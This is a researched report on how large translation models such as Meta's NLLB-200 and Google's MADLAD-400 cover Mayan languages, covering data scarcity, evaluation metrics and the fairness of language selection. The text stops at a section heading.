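# Indigenous and endangered languages in large translation models: gaps in coverage and quality, and their fairness

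## The Mayan languages, and how a translation model comes to support a language

Machine translation software turns text in one language into text in another, and the largest systems now cover many languages with a single model. Meta's NLLB-200, released in 2022, handles 200 languages, and a 2026 system from the company handles about 1,600. People speak nearly 7,000 languages, roughly 900 of them native to the Americas, according to *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Mager, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2023). Engineers have paid little attention to most of those 900. *NLP Progress in Indigenous Latin American Languages* (Tonja, Balouchzahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of the field's main archive of papers found work on only 22 of the 68 Indigenous languages that Mexico recognises.

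A translation system's coverage, the list of languages its makers say it supports, does not show how well it translates them. For some listed languages the output is unusable, and for others it resembles scripture because nearly all the available training text was scripture. All of these problems occur within the Mayan family, whose languages are spoken in Guatemala, Mexico and Belize. Two of these languages have more than a million speakers each, while another has about a dozen elderly native speakers left.

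### The family and its speakers

The Mayan family has about 30 languages (Lou, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024: *Curated Datasets and Neural Models for Machine Translation of Informal Registers*). All descend from Proto-Mayan, which had split into four branches some 3,000 years ago (Jiménez Sánchez, 2026: *Estado actual de los idiomas Mayas*). Speakers of one language often cannot understand another. Maya scribes wrote in glyphs from about 300 BC. Modern spelling uses Latin letters, with an apostrophe after consonants pronounced with a catch in the throat, as in K'iche'.

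Most speakers live in Guatemala, which recognises 22 of the languages. About 30% of Guatemalans, or four million people, is a better figure for native speakers than the 40 to 60% given by Lou and colleagues. *Nuestras voces por nuestros derechos* (2022), by the United Nations agencies UNFPA, OACNUDH and PNUD, reports that in the 2018 census 29.7% of people aged four or over had learned to speak in an Indigenous language, almost always a Mayan one, while 41.7% of the population identified as Maya. Jiménez Sánchez adds that Maya people themselves put their share of the population at around 60%, whether or not each person speaks a Mayan language. The 40 to 60% range therefore looks like an estimate of Maya identity.

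Q'eqchi' and K'iche' each have a little over a million speakers. Yucatec Maya, spoken mainly in Mexico, has between half a million and a million. Itza', spoken in the northern department of Petén, has far fewer. In 2002, 966 people gave it as their first language, and in 2018, 406 did. Even 406 may be too high, since only 65 of the people who identified as Itza' gave the language as their first. Juan Yax, an Itza' speaker whom Jiménez Sánchez interviewed, counted 12 native speakers, all over 70, and about 20 speakers including recent learners.

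A language is low-resource when little digital text exists to train software on, however many people speak it. It is endangered when children are ceasing to learn it. Javanese, with 95 million speakers, counts as low-resource, as Mager and colleagues point out, while French, with 64 million native speakers, is among the most studied languages in the field. Speaker numbers and available text are also mismatched across the Mayan family. In the table below, the speaker figures and the shares of people who have changed language come from the census. The last column gives the total number of sentences with Spanish translations that Lou and colleagues gathered from the Bible, the Jehovah's Witnesses website and translations of Mozilla's software, excluding the dictionary examples they extracted themselves.

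| Language | First-language speakers in Guatemala, 2018 | Members of the community with another first language | Sentences paired with Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 1,127,387 | 8.4% | 117,722 |
| K'iche' | 1,054,818 | 31.8% | 91,949 |
| Mam | 590,641 | 22.3% | 131,850 |
| Kaqchikel | 411,089 | 58.6% | 90,859 |
| Q'anjob'al | 166,261 | 10.2% | 0 |
| Ixil | 114,997 | 5.6% | 1,955 |
| Tz'utujil | 72,436 | 30.7% | 0 |
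| Itza' | 406 | 97.5% | 0 |

The Ixil have kept their language at least as well as any other Mayan community in Guatemala, yet the paired text for Ixil amounts to fewer than 2,000 fragments from software. Kaqchikel has some 90,000 sentence pairs, although more than half the community now has another first language, up from 41.9% in 2002. Both languages are low-resource, since well-served languages have millions of pairs. Itza' is both endangered and low-resource. Linguists have documented it thoroughly, but a dictionary and a grammar do not contain the thousands of aligned sentences that a model needs.

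Jiménez Sánchez thinks the family is in a worse state than these census shares suggest. He calls the situation critical for every language except Q'eqchi', Akateko and Uspanteko, because in nearly all the communities fewer young children were learning the language in 2018 than in 2002. Many parents have deliberately not passed their language on. One community authority told the UN agencies' researchers about growing up in a home where the parents refused to use K'iche' so that the children would not face discrimination at school.

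### Where people use the languages, and who sets the written standard

People speak Mayan languages at home, with neighbours and in the market, but far less in government offices, schools, clinics or the press. Guatemala's National Languages Law of 2003 requires the state to publish information and offer health and justice services in these languages. But the state's Covid-19 vaccination website took registrations only in Spanish, although 38.6% of people with a Mayan mother tongue speak no other language. Bilingual schooling in Guatemala often stops after the first primary grades. In the Mexican state of Chiapas, bilingual schools teach up to 80% of their content in Spanish, according to Cuarto Poder's *Reconocen una nueva lengua*.

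Few speakers of Mayan languages read them. Among Indigenous Guatemalans aged seven or over who can read, 86.6% first learned to read in Spanish. Only 1.6%, about 60,000 people, first learned in K'iche', which has a million speakers. With so few readers, there is little reason to publish in these languages. Translation models learn only from written text, so they have little to train on.

The Academia de Lenguas Mayas de Guatemala (ALMG), the Guatemalan Academy of Mayan Languages, sets the written standard. Congress created it in 1990 as an autonomous, state-funded institution under Maya control. It publishes dictionaries, supports literacy work and promotes a unified alphabet that dates from 1987. Before then, writers used several competing alphabets, and Mam writers were still arguing in the 1990s over whether to distinguish ten vowels or five. The academy's budget is modest for 22 languages.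 It fell from 40 million quetzales in 2025 to 32 million in 2026, and most of it goes on administration. That November President Bernardo Arévalo opened a school of Mayan languages in Quetzaltenango, as Naya (2026) reported in *Presidente de Guatemala inauguró escuela de Lenguas Mayas*.

Pronunciation and vocabulary vary within most of the languages, often from one town to the next, and the line between a dialect and a language is partly political. Guatemala's census listed 21 Mayan languages in 2002 and 22 in 2018, after adding Chalchiteko, which some linguists consider a dialect of Awakateko. In 2026 people in the town of Cubulco were seeking recognition for K'ub'ul, which the ALMG regards as a variant of Achi. Prensa Libre's *El caso k’ub’ul abre el debate* (2026) framed the case as a question of what separates a variant from a language and who decides.

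### How a language enters a model

That question also has a technical side, because a language needs a code before it can enter a translation model. Engineers label each text with a code, usually three letters from an international standard, such as *kek* for Q'eqchi', *quc* for K'iche' or *itz* for Itza'. In a multilingual model, the code becomes a special symbol that accompanies the text and determines the output language. A variety without its own code is either left out or included under the code of a neighbouring language. If K'ub'ul remains classified as a variant of Achi, its texts will carry the Achi code, and users will not be able to choose between the two.

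Next, crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, gather text, and language identification software guesses which language each page is in. The software can choose only among languages for which its makers had samples, so a page in another small language may be labeled as a larger related language or discarded. Informal writing makes the guess harder, because people mix in Spanish and replace letters that their keyboards lack. A lot of Mayan text is also in PDF files, which software reads badly. In one Mam dictionary that Lou and colleagues processed, "õ" appeared wherever "xh" belonged, and they noticed only when they compared the text with other Mam sources.

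Most of the text a crawler finds is monolingual, but a translation model learns chiefly from parallel text, which is the same sentences in two languages. Mager and colleagues estimate that an Indigenous language of the Americas usually has between 4,000 and 20,000 sentence pairs. Where there are none, bilingual speakers can translate sentences from Spanish, but this costs money, and the translations tend to carry over the topics and even the grammar of the originals. Back-translation is cheaper. An early version of the model translates monolingual Mayan text into rough Spanish, and engineers then train on the rough Spanish paired with the original Mayan sentences. This requires monolingual text and a good enough early model, so it helps least with the languages that have the least data.

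Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so that the human translations in the data become more probable. For sentence pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) and parameters θ, it looks for the θ that maximises

Σᵢ log p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ; θ)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to translation Yᵢ given source sentence Xᵢ. Every pair contributes one term to the sum, so a language with few pairs has almost no influence on the result. Engineers compensate by repeating the sentences of the smaller languages. Lou and colleagues made each language's weight proportional to its number of sentences raised to the power 0.7. They had 263,806 training pairs for Yucatec Maya and 2,280 for Ixil, a ratio of about 116 to 1, and the adjustment reduced it to about 28 to 1. Repetition adds no new words, however, and a language with no training pairs at all gains nothing from it.

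The last requirement is a benchmark, a fixed set of test sentences with reference translations, which engineers must keep out of the training data. The smallest languages can have too few sentences for both testing and training. Lou and colleagues set aside 1,000 sentences per language for testing. For Achi, Awakateko, Itza' and Sipakapense, they put the rest into a development set, which they used to decide when to stop training, and had none left to train on. Kaqchikel had 90,859 training pairs but no test set, so the experiment did not measure how well the models translated it. A company without a test set for a language can leave it off its list of supported languages or include it untested.

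### Why relatives matter

A single model for many languages can help those with little text because the same parameters serve all of them. Learning to produce Spanish from a quarter of a million Yucatec Maya pairs is equally useful for translating Ixil into Spanish. Related languages also share words, such as those for "snail" (*pur*) and "thick" (*pim*), which are the same in K'iche', Kaqchikel, Tz'utujil, Poqomam, Uspanteko and Q'eqchi'. Translation models split words into pieces from a common vocabulary, so a piece learned from plentiful Q'eqchi' text can already have roughly the right meaning when it appears in scarce Uspanteko text. Grammatical patterns can carry over too. In tests by Lou and colleagues, models trained on all the Mayan languages together beat models trained on one language in every comparison but one.

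Much of this advantage disappears when the training set contains no related language. Meta trained NLLB-200 without any Mayan languages. To add K'iche', an engineer has to create a new language symbol, enlarge the table that stores the model's vocabulary, and fine-tune the model by continuing its training on K'iche' sentences. The model's Spanish training still helps, particularly when translating out of K'iche'. Translating into K'iche' is much harder because, Lou and colleagues estimate, the model starts with only a few dozen Spanish loanwords. Its vocabulary of word pieces also comes from other languages, so it probably splits K'iche' words in unhelpful places. Their explanation for the limited gains from NLLB-200 is plausible, but they did not isolate it by comparing NLLB-200 with a model of similar size whose training differed only in including Mayan text.

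### How BLEU and chrF work

Engineers usually judge a model's output by its overlap with a reference translation. The most common score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the proportion of sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the output is too short. Words must match exactly, which is a severe requirement for languages that express in one word what Spanish expresses in several.

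ChrF applies the same idea to sequences of characters:

chrF = (1 + β²) · chrP · chrR / (β² · chrP + chrR)

Here chrP (precision) is the proportion of the output's character sequences that also occur in the reference, and chrR (recall) is the proportion of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. Each is an average over sequences of one to six characters. The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words.

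Mager and colleagues illustrate the difference with a word from Wixárika, a Mexican language outside the Mayan family. In the sentence for "I have two brothers", the word *nep+we'iwa* consists of *ne* ("I"), *p+* (a marker of assertion), *we* (a plural marker) and *'iwa* ("brother"). Spanish has no equivalent of *p+*, so a model translating from Spanish may well omit it and produce *newe'iwa*. BLEU gives no credit for the word. For chrF, the sums are as follows:

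| Sequence length | Matches | Sequences in output | Sequences in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Dividing the matches by each of the other columns and averaging gives chrP = 0.660 and chrR = 0.488. The score is then 5 × 0.660 × 0.488 / (4 × 0.660 + 0.488) = 0.51, or 51 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. This reflects a nearly correct word more fairly than zero would, although a word can share many letters with the correct one and still have a different meaning.

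### Three gaps

The simplest way for a translation system to fail a language is not to cover it. NLLB-200 covers no Mayan language, which a K'iche' speaker can confirm from its list of supported languages.

Coverage from the wrong register is harder to detect. A register is the kind of language suited to a situation, such as scripture, news or talk at home. Google's MADLAD-400, a text collection with an accompanying translation model, includes Mayan languages, but their text comes from the Bible and the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Lou and colleagues describe the language of the Bible as overly formal and possibly archaic, and find the website closer to modern usage but still somewhat removed from everyday speech. A model trained on this text may translate a parable well but fail on a message about a sick child. This failure shows up only when the test sentences come from everyday speech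 rather than the same religious sources.

The remaining gap is poor output, where a model supports the language but translates it too inaccurately to be useful in any register. The usual cause is a shortage of all kinds of text, and a benchmark does reveal this problem if one exists for the language. Each gap needs a different remedy. A missing language needs a code and some initial text, and a language with poor output needs more text or better use of the existing text. Where the register is wrong, someone has to collect or write everyday sentences, because adding more scripture does not fix the problem.

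## NLLB-200: two hundred languages and no Mayan one

Meta released NLLB-200 in July 2022, when widely available translation systems covered about 130 languages. NLLB stands for No Language Left Behind, a project that aimed to reach 200 without lowering quality. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross et al., 2022) describes the work in about 190 pages and explains how the team chose the languages, so readers can compare the criteria with the final list.

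### How Meta drew up the list

The team started from FLORES-101, an earlier set of test sentences in 101 languages. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes these languages as covering a large share of the world's people and a wide range of scripts and families. None was an Indigenous language of the Americas.

The team then compiled more than 250 candidates and cut them to about 210. They considered all of the more than 300 languages with a Wikipedia edition. They gathered lists of languages spoken in various regions, focusing on Africa, and searched existing datasets for languages that had training text but no test set. They also considered speaker numbers and other "community-level variables" that they did not define.

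Linguists at commercial translation agencies then advised on whether each candidate had a standard written form. Without one, two translators may spell the same word differently, and a model that picks the other spelling will score lower on a benchmark that counts matching characters. The team left out many languages that lack a written standard or are mainly spoken. They also excluded languages with extremely few native speakers, because they were not comfortable including them without a plan for understanding each community's needs and the risks to it. They did not publish the cut-off for speaker numbers or the names of the rejected candidates.

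The final list has 204 entries but fewer languages, because eight languages appear in two scripts. NLLB-200 translates 202 of the entries; the other two had no training data. Fifty-five of the languages are African. Only three are Indigenous languages of the Americas: Ayacucho Quechua, Central Aymara and Guarani, all from South America. Google or Microsoft already offered translation for each of these three by June 2022.

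### The interviews with speakers

Before building NLLB-200, Meta's researchers interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages by video, for an hour and a half on average. Twelve of the languages come mainly from Africa, eight from South America, seven from Asia, five from North America and four from Europe. The paper names only a few of the languages, none of them Mayan. Most of the interviewees had emigrated to the United States or Europe, and 17 worked in technology. Costa-jussà and colleagues concede that such people may not represent their communities at home, but argue that emigrants keep close ties there and know more about the risks of technology.

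More than half of the interviewees feared that their languages would become endangered without sustained effort. Many thought translation could help, and interviewees often mentioned Wikipedia. An Igbo speaker hoped that better translation would let more people write about his culture in Igbo. The most common complaint about existing tools was poor quality. A Bhojpuri speaker found that correcting a machine translation took longer than translating the sentence by hand, and others had seen crude or offensive output in their languages.

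These conversations helped shape four principles for the project: to put underserved communities first, release the results openly, involve researchers from the humanities and social sciences, and document decisions critically. They also help explain why the team began its search with Wikipedia. There is no sign that interviewees proposed or vetoed particular languages. One Moroccan Arabic speaker asked for support for the different varieties of Arabic, and the list has ten Arabic entries, but the paper does not link the request to the list.

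### From test sentences to a trained model

Meta's test set, FLORES-200, consists of 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, averaging 21 words and professionally translated into every language on the list. Because the sentences are the same in every language, engineers can test translation between any two. The model's 202 entries give 202 × 201 = 40,602 translation directions.

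Translators and a separate group of reviewers first agreed on script, spelling and the handling of borrowed words. All the translators for a language then translated the same 200 sentences, and the reviewers commented on these before the translators continued. The reviewers then scored a 20% sample of the finished translation, which passed if it reached 90 out of 100. The process took 119 days per language on average and 287 at the longest, and Sicilian and Buginese were among the hardest languages. Later researchers still found errors in the translations.

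For 39 languages with little good parallel text, translators also produced about 6,000 sentences of training data, called NLLB-Seed, from English Wikipedia articles. The articles came from a Wikimedia list of topics that every edition should cover. The seed sentences did not go through the same review. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of topics reflects what English Wikipedia editors consider relevant.

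The team then collected text from the web and sorted it by language, using a classifier they had trained to recognise languages by sequences of two to five characters. English made up 10.1% of the classifier's training data and Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, 0.06%, so the team repeated sentences from languages with less data to narrow the gap. The classifier was nearly always right on clean sentences. On web sentences that an earlier version had found difficult, its average F1 score, which reflects both wrong labels and missed sentences, was 79 out of 100, against 64 for Google's open tool CLD3 on the languages both supported. The team's classifier scored only 0.8 for Umbundu, spoken in Angola.

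The language classifier had no label for any Mayan language, so it could only mislabel or discard a page in K'iche'. Classification and further cleaning reduced 107.9 billion paragraphs to 43.7 billion sentences, nearly half of them in English.

To find translations among these sentences, the team used encoders, programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists. An existing encoder served as the teacher. For each new language or group of related languages, a student encoder learned from the available parallel text to give a sentence numbers close to those the teacher gave its translation. Software then scored possible pairs:

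score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ½(a(x) + a(y))

Here cos(x, y) measures the similarity of sentences x and y, a(x) is the average similarity of x to its four nearest sentences in the other language, and a(y) is the same for y. Dividing by the mean of a(x) and a(y) lowers the scores of sentences that are similar to almost everything, such as short stock phrases. If x and y have a similarity of 0.80 and the two averages are 0.70 and 0.74, the score is 0.80 / 0.72 = 1.11. The team kept pairs that scored at least 1.06, which gave them 761 million pairs with English and 302 million between other languages.

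The number of mined sentence pairs depended on how much ordinary text the web held in each language. The scores below come from small trial systems that translated into English and were trained on both the existing pairs and the mined ones.

| Language | Sentence pairs before mining | Sentences found on the web | BLEU after mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papiamento | 5,000 | 28 million | 40.9 |
| Kabuverdianu | 6,000 | 227,000 | 4.9 |
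| Central Atlas Tamazight | 6,200 | 59,000 | 3.8 |
| Tamasheq (Latin script) | 10,200 | 23,000 | 1.2 |
| Buginese | 21,800 | 700,000 | 4.2 |
| Javanese | 86,000 | 27.2 million | 31.2 |

Papiamento and Kabuverdianu, both creoles related to Portuguese, started with about the same amount of parallel text. The hundredfold difference in their web text accounts for much of the gap between them.

Adding back-translated text brought the training data to more than 18 billion sentence pairs. NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts. At some layers, a small component sends each word piece to two of many specialised sub-networks, which reduces interference between unrelated languages. The model tended to overfit languages with little data, learning their few sentences too closely and becoming worse at new ones. The engineers therefore introduced these languages late in training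 and randomly switched off part of the sub-networks' output.

In a smaller version of the model, mining and back-translation raised the average chrF++ for the languages with the least data by 18.6 points when translating out of them into English, but by only 6.6 points when translating into them.

### The line of one million sentences

Meta classed a language as low-resource if it had fewer than a million distinct, publicly available sentence pairs with any other language on the list. Of the 204 entries, 150 were low-resource. Meta classed 84 as very low-resource because they had fewer than 100,000 pairs across all their pairings.

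The million-pair threshold measures published translations and is a poor guide to a language's wider standing. Norwegian Bokmål, the main written language of a rich country, falls below it, as does Serbian, while Tswana and Southern Sotho are above it. "Low-resource" in Meta's results therefore covers both state languages with abundant web text and languages such as Tamasheq, for which the team found almost no web text.

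Meta used the line to recruit interviewees, group results and decide how strictly to filter text, not to decide which languages to include. Lou and colleagues' counts would make Mam and Q'eqchi' low-resource and put K'iche' just inside the very low-resource group. Meta included dozens of languages with less parallel text than K'iche'.

### Possible reasons for the omission

Costa-jussà and colleagues give no reason for leaving out the Mayan family. Speaker numbers would explain the absence of Itza', but not of K'iche' or Q'eqchi', which have over a million speakers each. The list includes Friulian, Ligurian and Silesian, each with well under a million speakers, and Faroese, with roughly 70,000.

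The requirement for a written standard does not explain the absence of Mayan languages either. The Guatemalan Academy of Mayan Languages had maintained a unified alphabet for three decades, and Meta included Kashmiri and Central Kanuri even though each is written in two competing scripts. The related exclusion of mainly oral languages is a more plausible explanation. Few speakers of Mayan languages learned to read in them, so a linguist at an agency could reasonably have classed the whole family as mainly oral. But Tamasheq, which Meta included, could be classed the same way, and nobody outside the project can tell how strictly the team applied the rule.

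Wikipedia probably mattered more. Quechua, Aymara and Guarani all had editions in 2022, while no Mayan language appears to have had one. A language without an edition had to be chosen another way, such as from the regional lists, which favoured Africa. Wikipedia doesn't fully explain the selection, though, because the paper says only that "many" of the chosen languages had a presence there, and about a hundred or more languages with an edition were left out.

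Given the table above, a shortage of parallel text does not convincingly explain why Meta left out the Mayan languages. Most Mayan parallel text is religious, but Meta trained on Bible translations in 155 languages, so in principle it could have used this text too. It is harder to judge whether the web held enough other text in K'iche' or Q'eqchi' to mine, since the paper gives no figures for languages off the list. The Mayan languages also have no large relative to train alongside, as the encoder for Sicilian did with Italian and the one for Silesian did with Polish. But Quechua, Aymara and Guarani have no such relative either, and Meta included them.

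Finding translators for Mayan languages would have been difficult. The agencies wanted native speakers who were educated in the language, fluent in English, and had at least two or three years of professional experience. They also wanted a second set of reviewers, who usually had five years. Bilingual speakers of Mayan languages mostly know Spanish, and schooling in the languages often ends after the first primary grades. But the team relaxed its rules when it chose to. Agencies accepted reviewers without a degree if they had long commercial experience, and produced four Arabic varieties by adapting the Modern Standard Arabic text. Half of the Ligurian seed data was translated through Italian because the team had a Ligurian-speaking member. K'iche' could have been translated through Spanish in a similar way.

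The most plausible explanation is therefore that several disadvantages added up. The starting list included no Indigenous languages of the Americas, the Wikipedia search left out the Mayan family, and the regional effort focused on Africa. Given the cost of finding translators, nobody then had a reason to reconsider. This is an inference from the published criteria, and Meta could confirm or refute it by releasing the longer list of candidates.

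### A large advance, unevenly shared

Meta had good grounds for calling the project a breakthrough. It said in its announcement that widely used translation tools covered fewer than 25 African languages, many of them poorly, while NLLB-200 covered 55. The company released the model, the test set and the language identification tool, and offered up to $200,000 in grants to non-profit organisations that wanted to use them. The model's licence allows only non-commercial use.

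*Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) reports an average BLEU of 24.0 over the 101 older FLORES languages, against 16.7 for the best earlier system, an improvement of 44%. Human judges rated how well translations in 55 language directions preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.26, and 38 directions scored above 4. Four months after the release, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors, who deleted only 0.13% of the articles they had made with it, the lowest share for any engine. The deletion rate is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because small Wikipedias may have few people checking new articles.

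The 44% also excludes every Indigenous language of the Americas, because FLORES-101 had none. Other results for the three that Meta added are less encouraging. A smaller version of the model, built for Wikipedia, scored 28.4 on chrF++ when translating from Spanish into Aymara and 29.2 into Quechua, compared with 43.8 into Hausa. Scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Aymara and Quechua speakers benefited much less from coverage than Hausa speakers did.

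Researchers on Mayan languages object to the project's priorities. Lou and colleagues call it unfortunate that a project for underrepresented languages included "not a single Mayan language". Meta did add six regional languages of Italy (Friulian, Ligurian, Lombard, Sardinian, Sicilian and Venetian), none of which Google or Microsoft supported. Nearly all their speakers also know Italian, whereas many Guatemalans with a Mayan mother tongue speak no other language. Italian text made some of the six relatively easy to add, so dropping one would not have freed enough resources to add K'iche'. But the project's first principle was to prioritize underserved communities, and by that standard K'iche' had the stronger claim.

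Meta's NLLB-200 is still an achievement for speakers of Igbo and Luganda, but an average score over its 200 languages cannot show whether the choice of those languages was fair.

### How the list spread

The omission had effects beyond Meta's own model because FLORES-200 became a standard benchmark. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes the FLORES series as particularly influential and the 200-language version as the most comprehensive multilingual translation test to date. A laboratory that wants to compare a new model with published results will naturally report scores on it. Improving a model's Friulian raises its average score, but adding K'iche' does not, because the benchmark contains no K'iche' sentences. The benchmark therefore gives engineers no incentive to work on K'iche'.

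Other developers who reuse NLLB-200 start with the same list of languages. *AI-based services for inclusive language learning in immersive XR environments* describes a virtual-reality learning platform that passes transcribed speech to a small version of NLLB-200. Without further training, the platform cannot offer a Mayan language. Lou and colleagues had to fine-tune NLLB-200 before it could translate any. Researchers who sort web pages with Meta's released classifier face the same restriction earlier in the process, because it does not label Mayan text as Mayan.

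Anyone with qualified translators can add a language to the FLORES list by translating the 2,009 test sentences, out of 3,001, that Meta published. As *Languages Still Left Behind* recounts, researchers have done so for Erzya and Tuvan, spoken in Russia, and for Emakhuwa, spoken in Mozambique. Each addition needed people with the time and money to do work that Meta had paid for in the original languages. Google's MADLAD-400 covers some Mayan languages because its builders started from text on the web rather than from the FLORES list.

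## MADLAD-400 and Google Translate: Mayan languages learned from religious text and the web

Google covers Mayan languages in MADLAD-400, a free collection of web text that it released in 2023 together with translation models, and in Google Translate, which added Q'eqchi' in 2024. Both grew out of research into translating languages with little or no parallel text.

### From web pages to 419 languages

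In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) started from every snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, up to August 2022. They deleted repeated lines and any page without at least three lines of 200 or more characters. They then used software that could recognise 498 languages to predict the language of each sentence, and labelled each page with the language predicted for most of its sentences. The resulting dataset had about five trillion tokens, or word pieces.

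After reading samples from 30 languages, the team wrote rules for identifying questionable sentences. A sentence was questionable if it was very short or very long, consisted mostly of capitalised words or symbols, or had a different language label from the rest of its page. They deleted any page with fewer than five sentences or more than 20% questionable sentences, which left about 2.8 trillion tokens.

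Kudugunta and Caswell then divided the 498 languages between them and read 20 documents in each. They did not speak most of the languages, so they looked for obvious junk, searched the web for sample sentences and checked page addresses for clues. They dropped a language if most of its text was noise or if it had 20 or fewer documents. They argued that keeping such languages would be "representation washing", which gives a false impression of how many languages a collection covers.

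The audit removed 79 languages, leaving 419, of which 66 are from the Americas. The auditors also found serious mistakes by the software, which had, for example, labelled text in Gilbertese, a language of Kiribati in the Pacific, as Chokwe, a language of Angola. They found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages and text from the Jehovah's Witnesses in 37. They admit that people who do not speak a language cannot detect clumsy or machine-generated writing in it.

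### The Mayan text that remained

Fourteen Mayan languages remained after the audit. The table below gives their character counts before and after page-level filtering, with the source the auditors noted in the last column.

| Language | Documents kept | Characters before filtering | Characters kept | Source noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucatec Maya | 4,000 | 36.8 million | 17.2 million | none |
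| Tzotzil | 1,400 | 15.9 million | 10.6 million | Bible, Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Mam | 1,500 | 70.4 million | 7.2 million | Bible, Jehovah's Witnesses |
| K'iche' | 1,500 | 16.6 million | 6.4 million | Bible |
| Tzeltal | 702 | 9.3 million | 5.6 million | Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Q'eqchi' | 782 | 13.6 million | 4.4 million | Bible, Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Kaqchikel | 617 | 7.6 million | 4.2 million | Bible |
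| Tojolab'al | 452 | 4.3 million | 3.3 million | Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Wastek | 569 | 4.4 million | 3.1 million | Bible |
| Ch'ol | 366 | 3.6 million | 2.0 million | Bible |
| Popti' | 303 | 15.7 million | 1.7 million | Bible |
| Tz'utujil | 136 | 1.9 million | 0.9 million | Bible |
| Akateko | 126 | 1.1 million | 0.9 million | Bible |
| Chuj | 77 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | Bible |

For 13 of the 14 languages, the audit notes support Lou and colleagues' report that this text is religious in origin. For Yucatec Maya, the auditors wrote only "ok", which is weak evidence that the text is secular, because noting the source was optional and they read 20 documents out of thousands.

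The 14 languages together have about 68 million characters of text, while Faroese, which has far fewer speakers than K'iche', has 315 million. The K'iche' text is perhaps one and a half times as long as an English Bible, and the Chuj text is only about as long as a few books of the Bible.

The auditors also approved a sample of Q'anjob'al, again from the Bible, but the language is missing from the final collection, presumably because too few documents were left. Ixil, Achi and Itza' could not be included because the software had no labels for them. The software must have labeled any Achi pages the crawler found as another language, perhaps K'iche', a close relative.

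Filtering removed about 90% of the characters labelled Mam and Popti'. Much of this was probably junk. In an earlier round of the audit, the sample labelled Popti' consisted of "home loan" repeated. But the filters may also have removed real everyday writing. A page on which people switch between K'iche' and Spanish can fail because its sentences are labelled as different languages, and a page of short messages can fail because it has too few long lines. Chapters of scripture easily pass both tests. Kudugunta and colleagues did not measure how much everyday Mayan text the filters removed.

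### The dataset and the translation model

MADLAD-400 contains no translations, so the team trained its translation models on both MADLAD-400 and 4.1 billion pairs of translated sentences from public sources such as Wikipedia, TED talk subtitles and the proceedings of the European Parliament. These pairs covered 156 languages. The largest model, with 10.7 billion parameters, covers more than 450, so it learned some 300 languages from monolingual text alone.

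All the Mayan languages are in that group. The team lists parallel text for only two Indigenous languages of the Americas, Guarani and Inuktitut, which is spoken in the Canadian Arctic.

Parallel text for Mayan languages existed, but Kudugunta and colleagues had not collected any for K'iche'. Their sources did not include a Bible corpus or the Jehovah's Witnesses' translations. Lou and colleagues' collection has almost 92,000 K'iche' pairs, many times more than the 7,959 in MADLAD's smallest language pair, Zulu and English.

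### Learning to translate without translations

Caswell and Bapna (2022) explain in *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate* how a model can translate into a language like K'iche' without ever seeing a K'iche' sentence next to its English or Spanish equivalent. Google had applied the method to 1,138 languages, only 112 of which had parallel text. MADLAD's translation models use a version of the same method.

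The model trains at once on translation, for languages that have parallel text, and on predicting stretches deleted from sentences in monolingual text. In the Q'eqchi' sentence *Sa' li qaatinob'aal yo xch'ikb'al rib' naab'al ab'lil aatin* ("Many loanwords are entering our language"), for example, the deleted stretch might be *ab'lil aatin*, "loanword". To fill the gap, the model can learn which words occur together from other Q'eqchi' text, without translations.

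MADLAD's engineers gave the two tasks equal weight, so training amounts to maximising

½ · mean log p(y | x, t) + ½ · mean log p(m | g, t)

Here y is the human translation of sentence x, g is a sentence with gaps, m is the missing text, and t is the symbol for the output language. K'iche' contributes only to the right-hand term.

The symbol t connects the tasks because both use it. The French symbol may accompany an English sentence to translate or a French sentence with gaps to fill. In both cases the correct output is fluent French close in meaning to the input, so the model learns to produce that when it sees the symbol. If this carries over to K'iche', the model will turn an English sentence with the K'iche' symbol into a K'iche' sentence with roughly the same meaning.

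For this to work, the model's representation of a K'iche' word must end up close to that of the English word with the same meaning. No training example pairs the two, so the model has to link them indirectly. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts in every language. Names, numerals and loanwords look the same in several languages, which gives the model points of reference. Closely related languages provide many more of these, particularly if one of them has parallel text.

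MADLAD's models also show how much translation quality depends on parallel text in other languages. Kudugunta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the monolingual collection alone and showed it ten sample translations before each test sentence. It scored 4.5 out of 100 on chrF when translating into K'iche', while the 10.7-billion-parameter translation model scored 14.2 without any K'iche' examples. The models differ in design and size as well as training data, so the gap is only a rough indication.

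Once a model can translate a little, engineers can use back-translation to improve it. The team took up to two million sentences in each language and had a smaller model translate them to and from English. They discarded pairs that looked like copies, had very different lengths or were in the wrong language. They also translated sentences into the other language and back, and discarded those that differed too much from the original. Training on the remaining pairs raised the average chrF into the FLORES-200 languages by 3 points. On a Google test set of 38 mostly smaller languages, including K'iche' and Yucatec Maya, the average chrF into the languages did not improve (26.2 before and 26.1 after). One likely reason is that a model that translates a language very badly cannot produce useful training pairs for it.

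### Tests on K'iche' and Yucatec Maya

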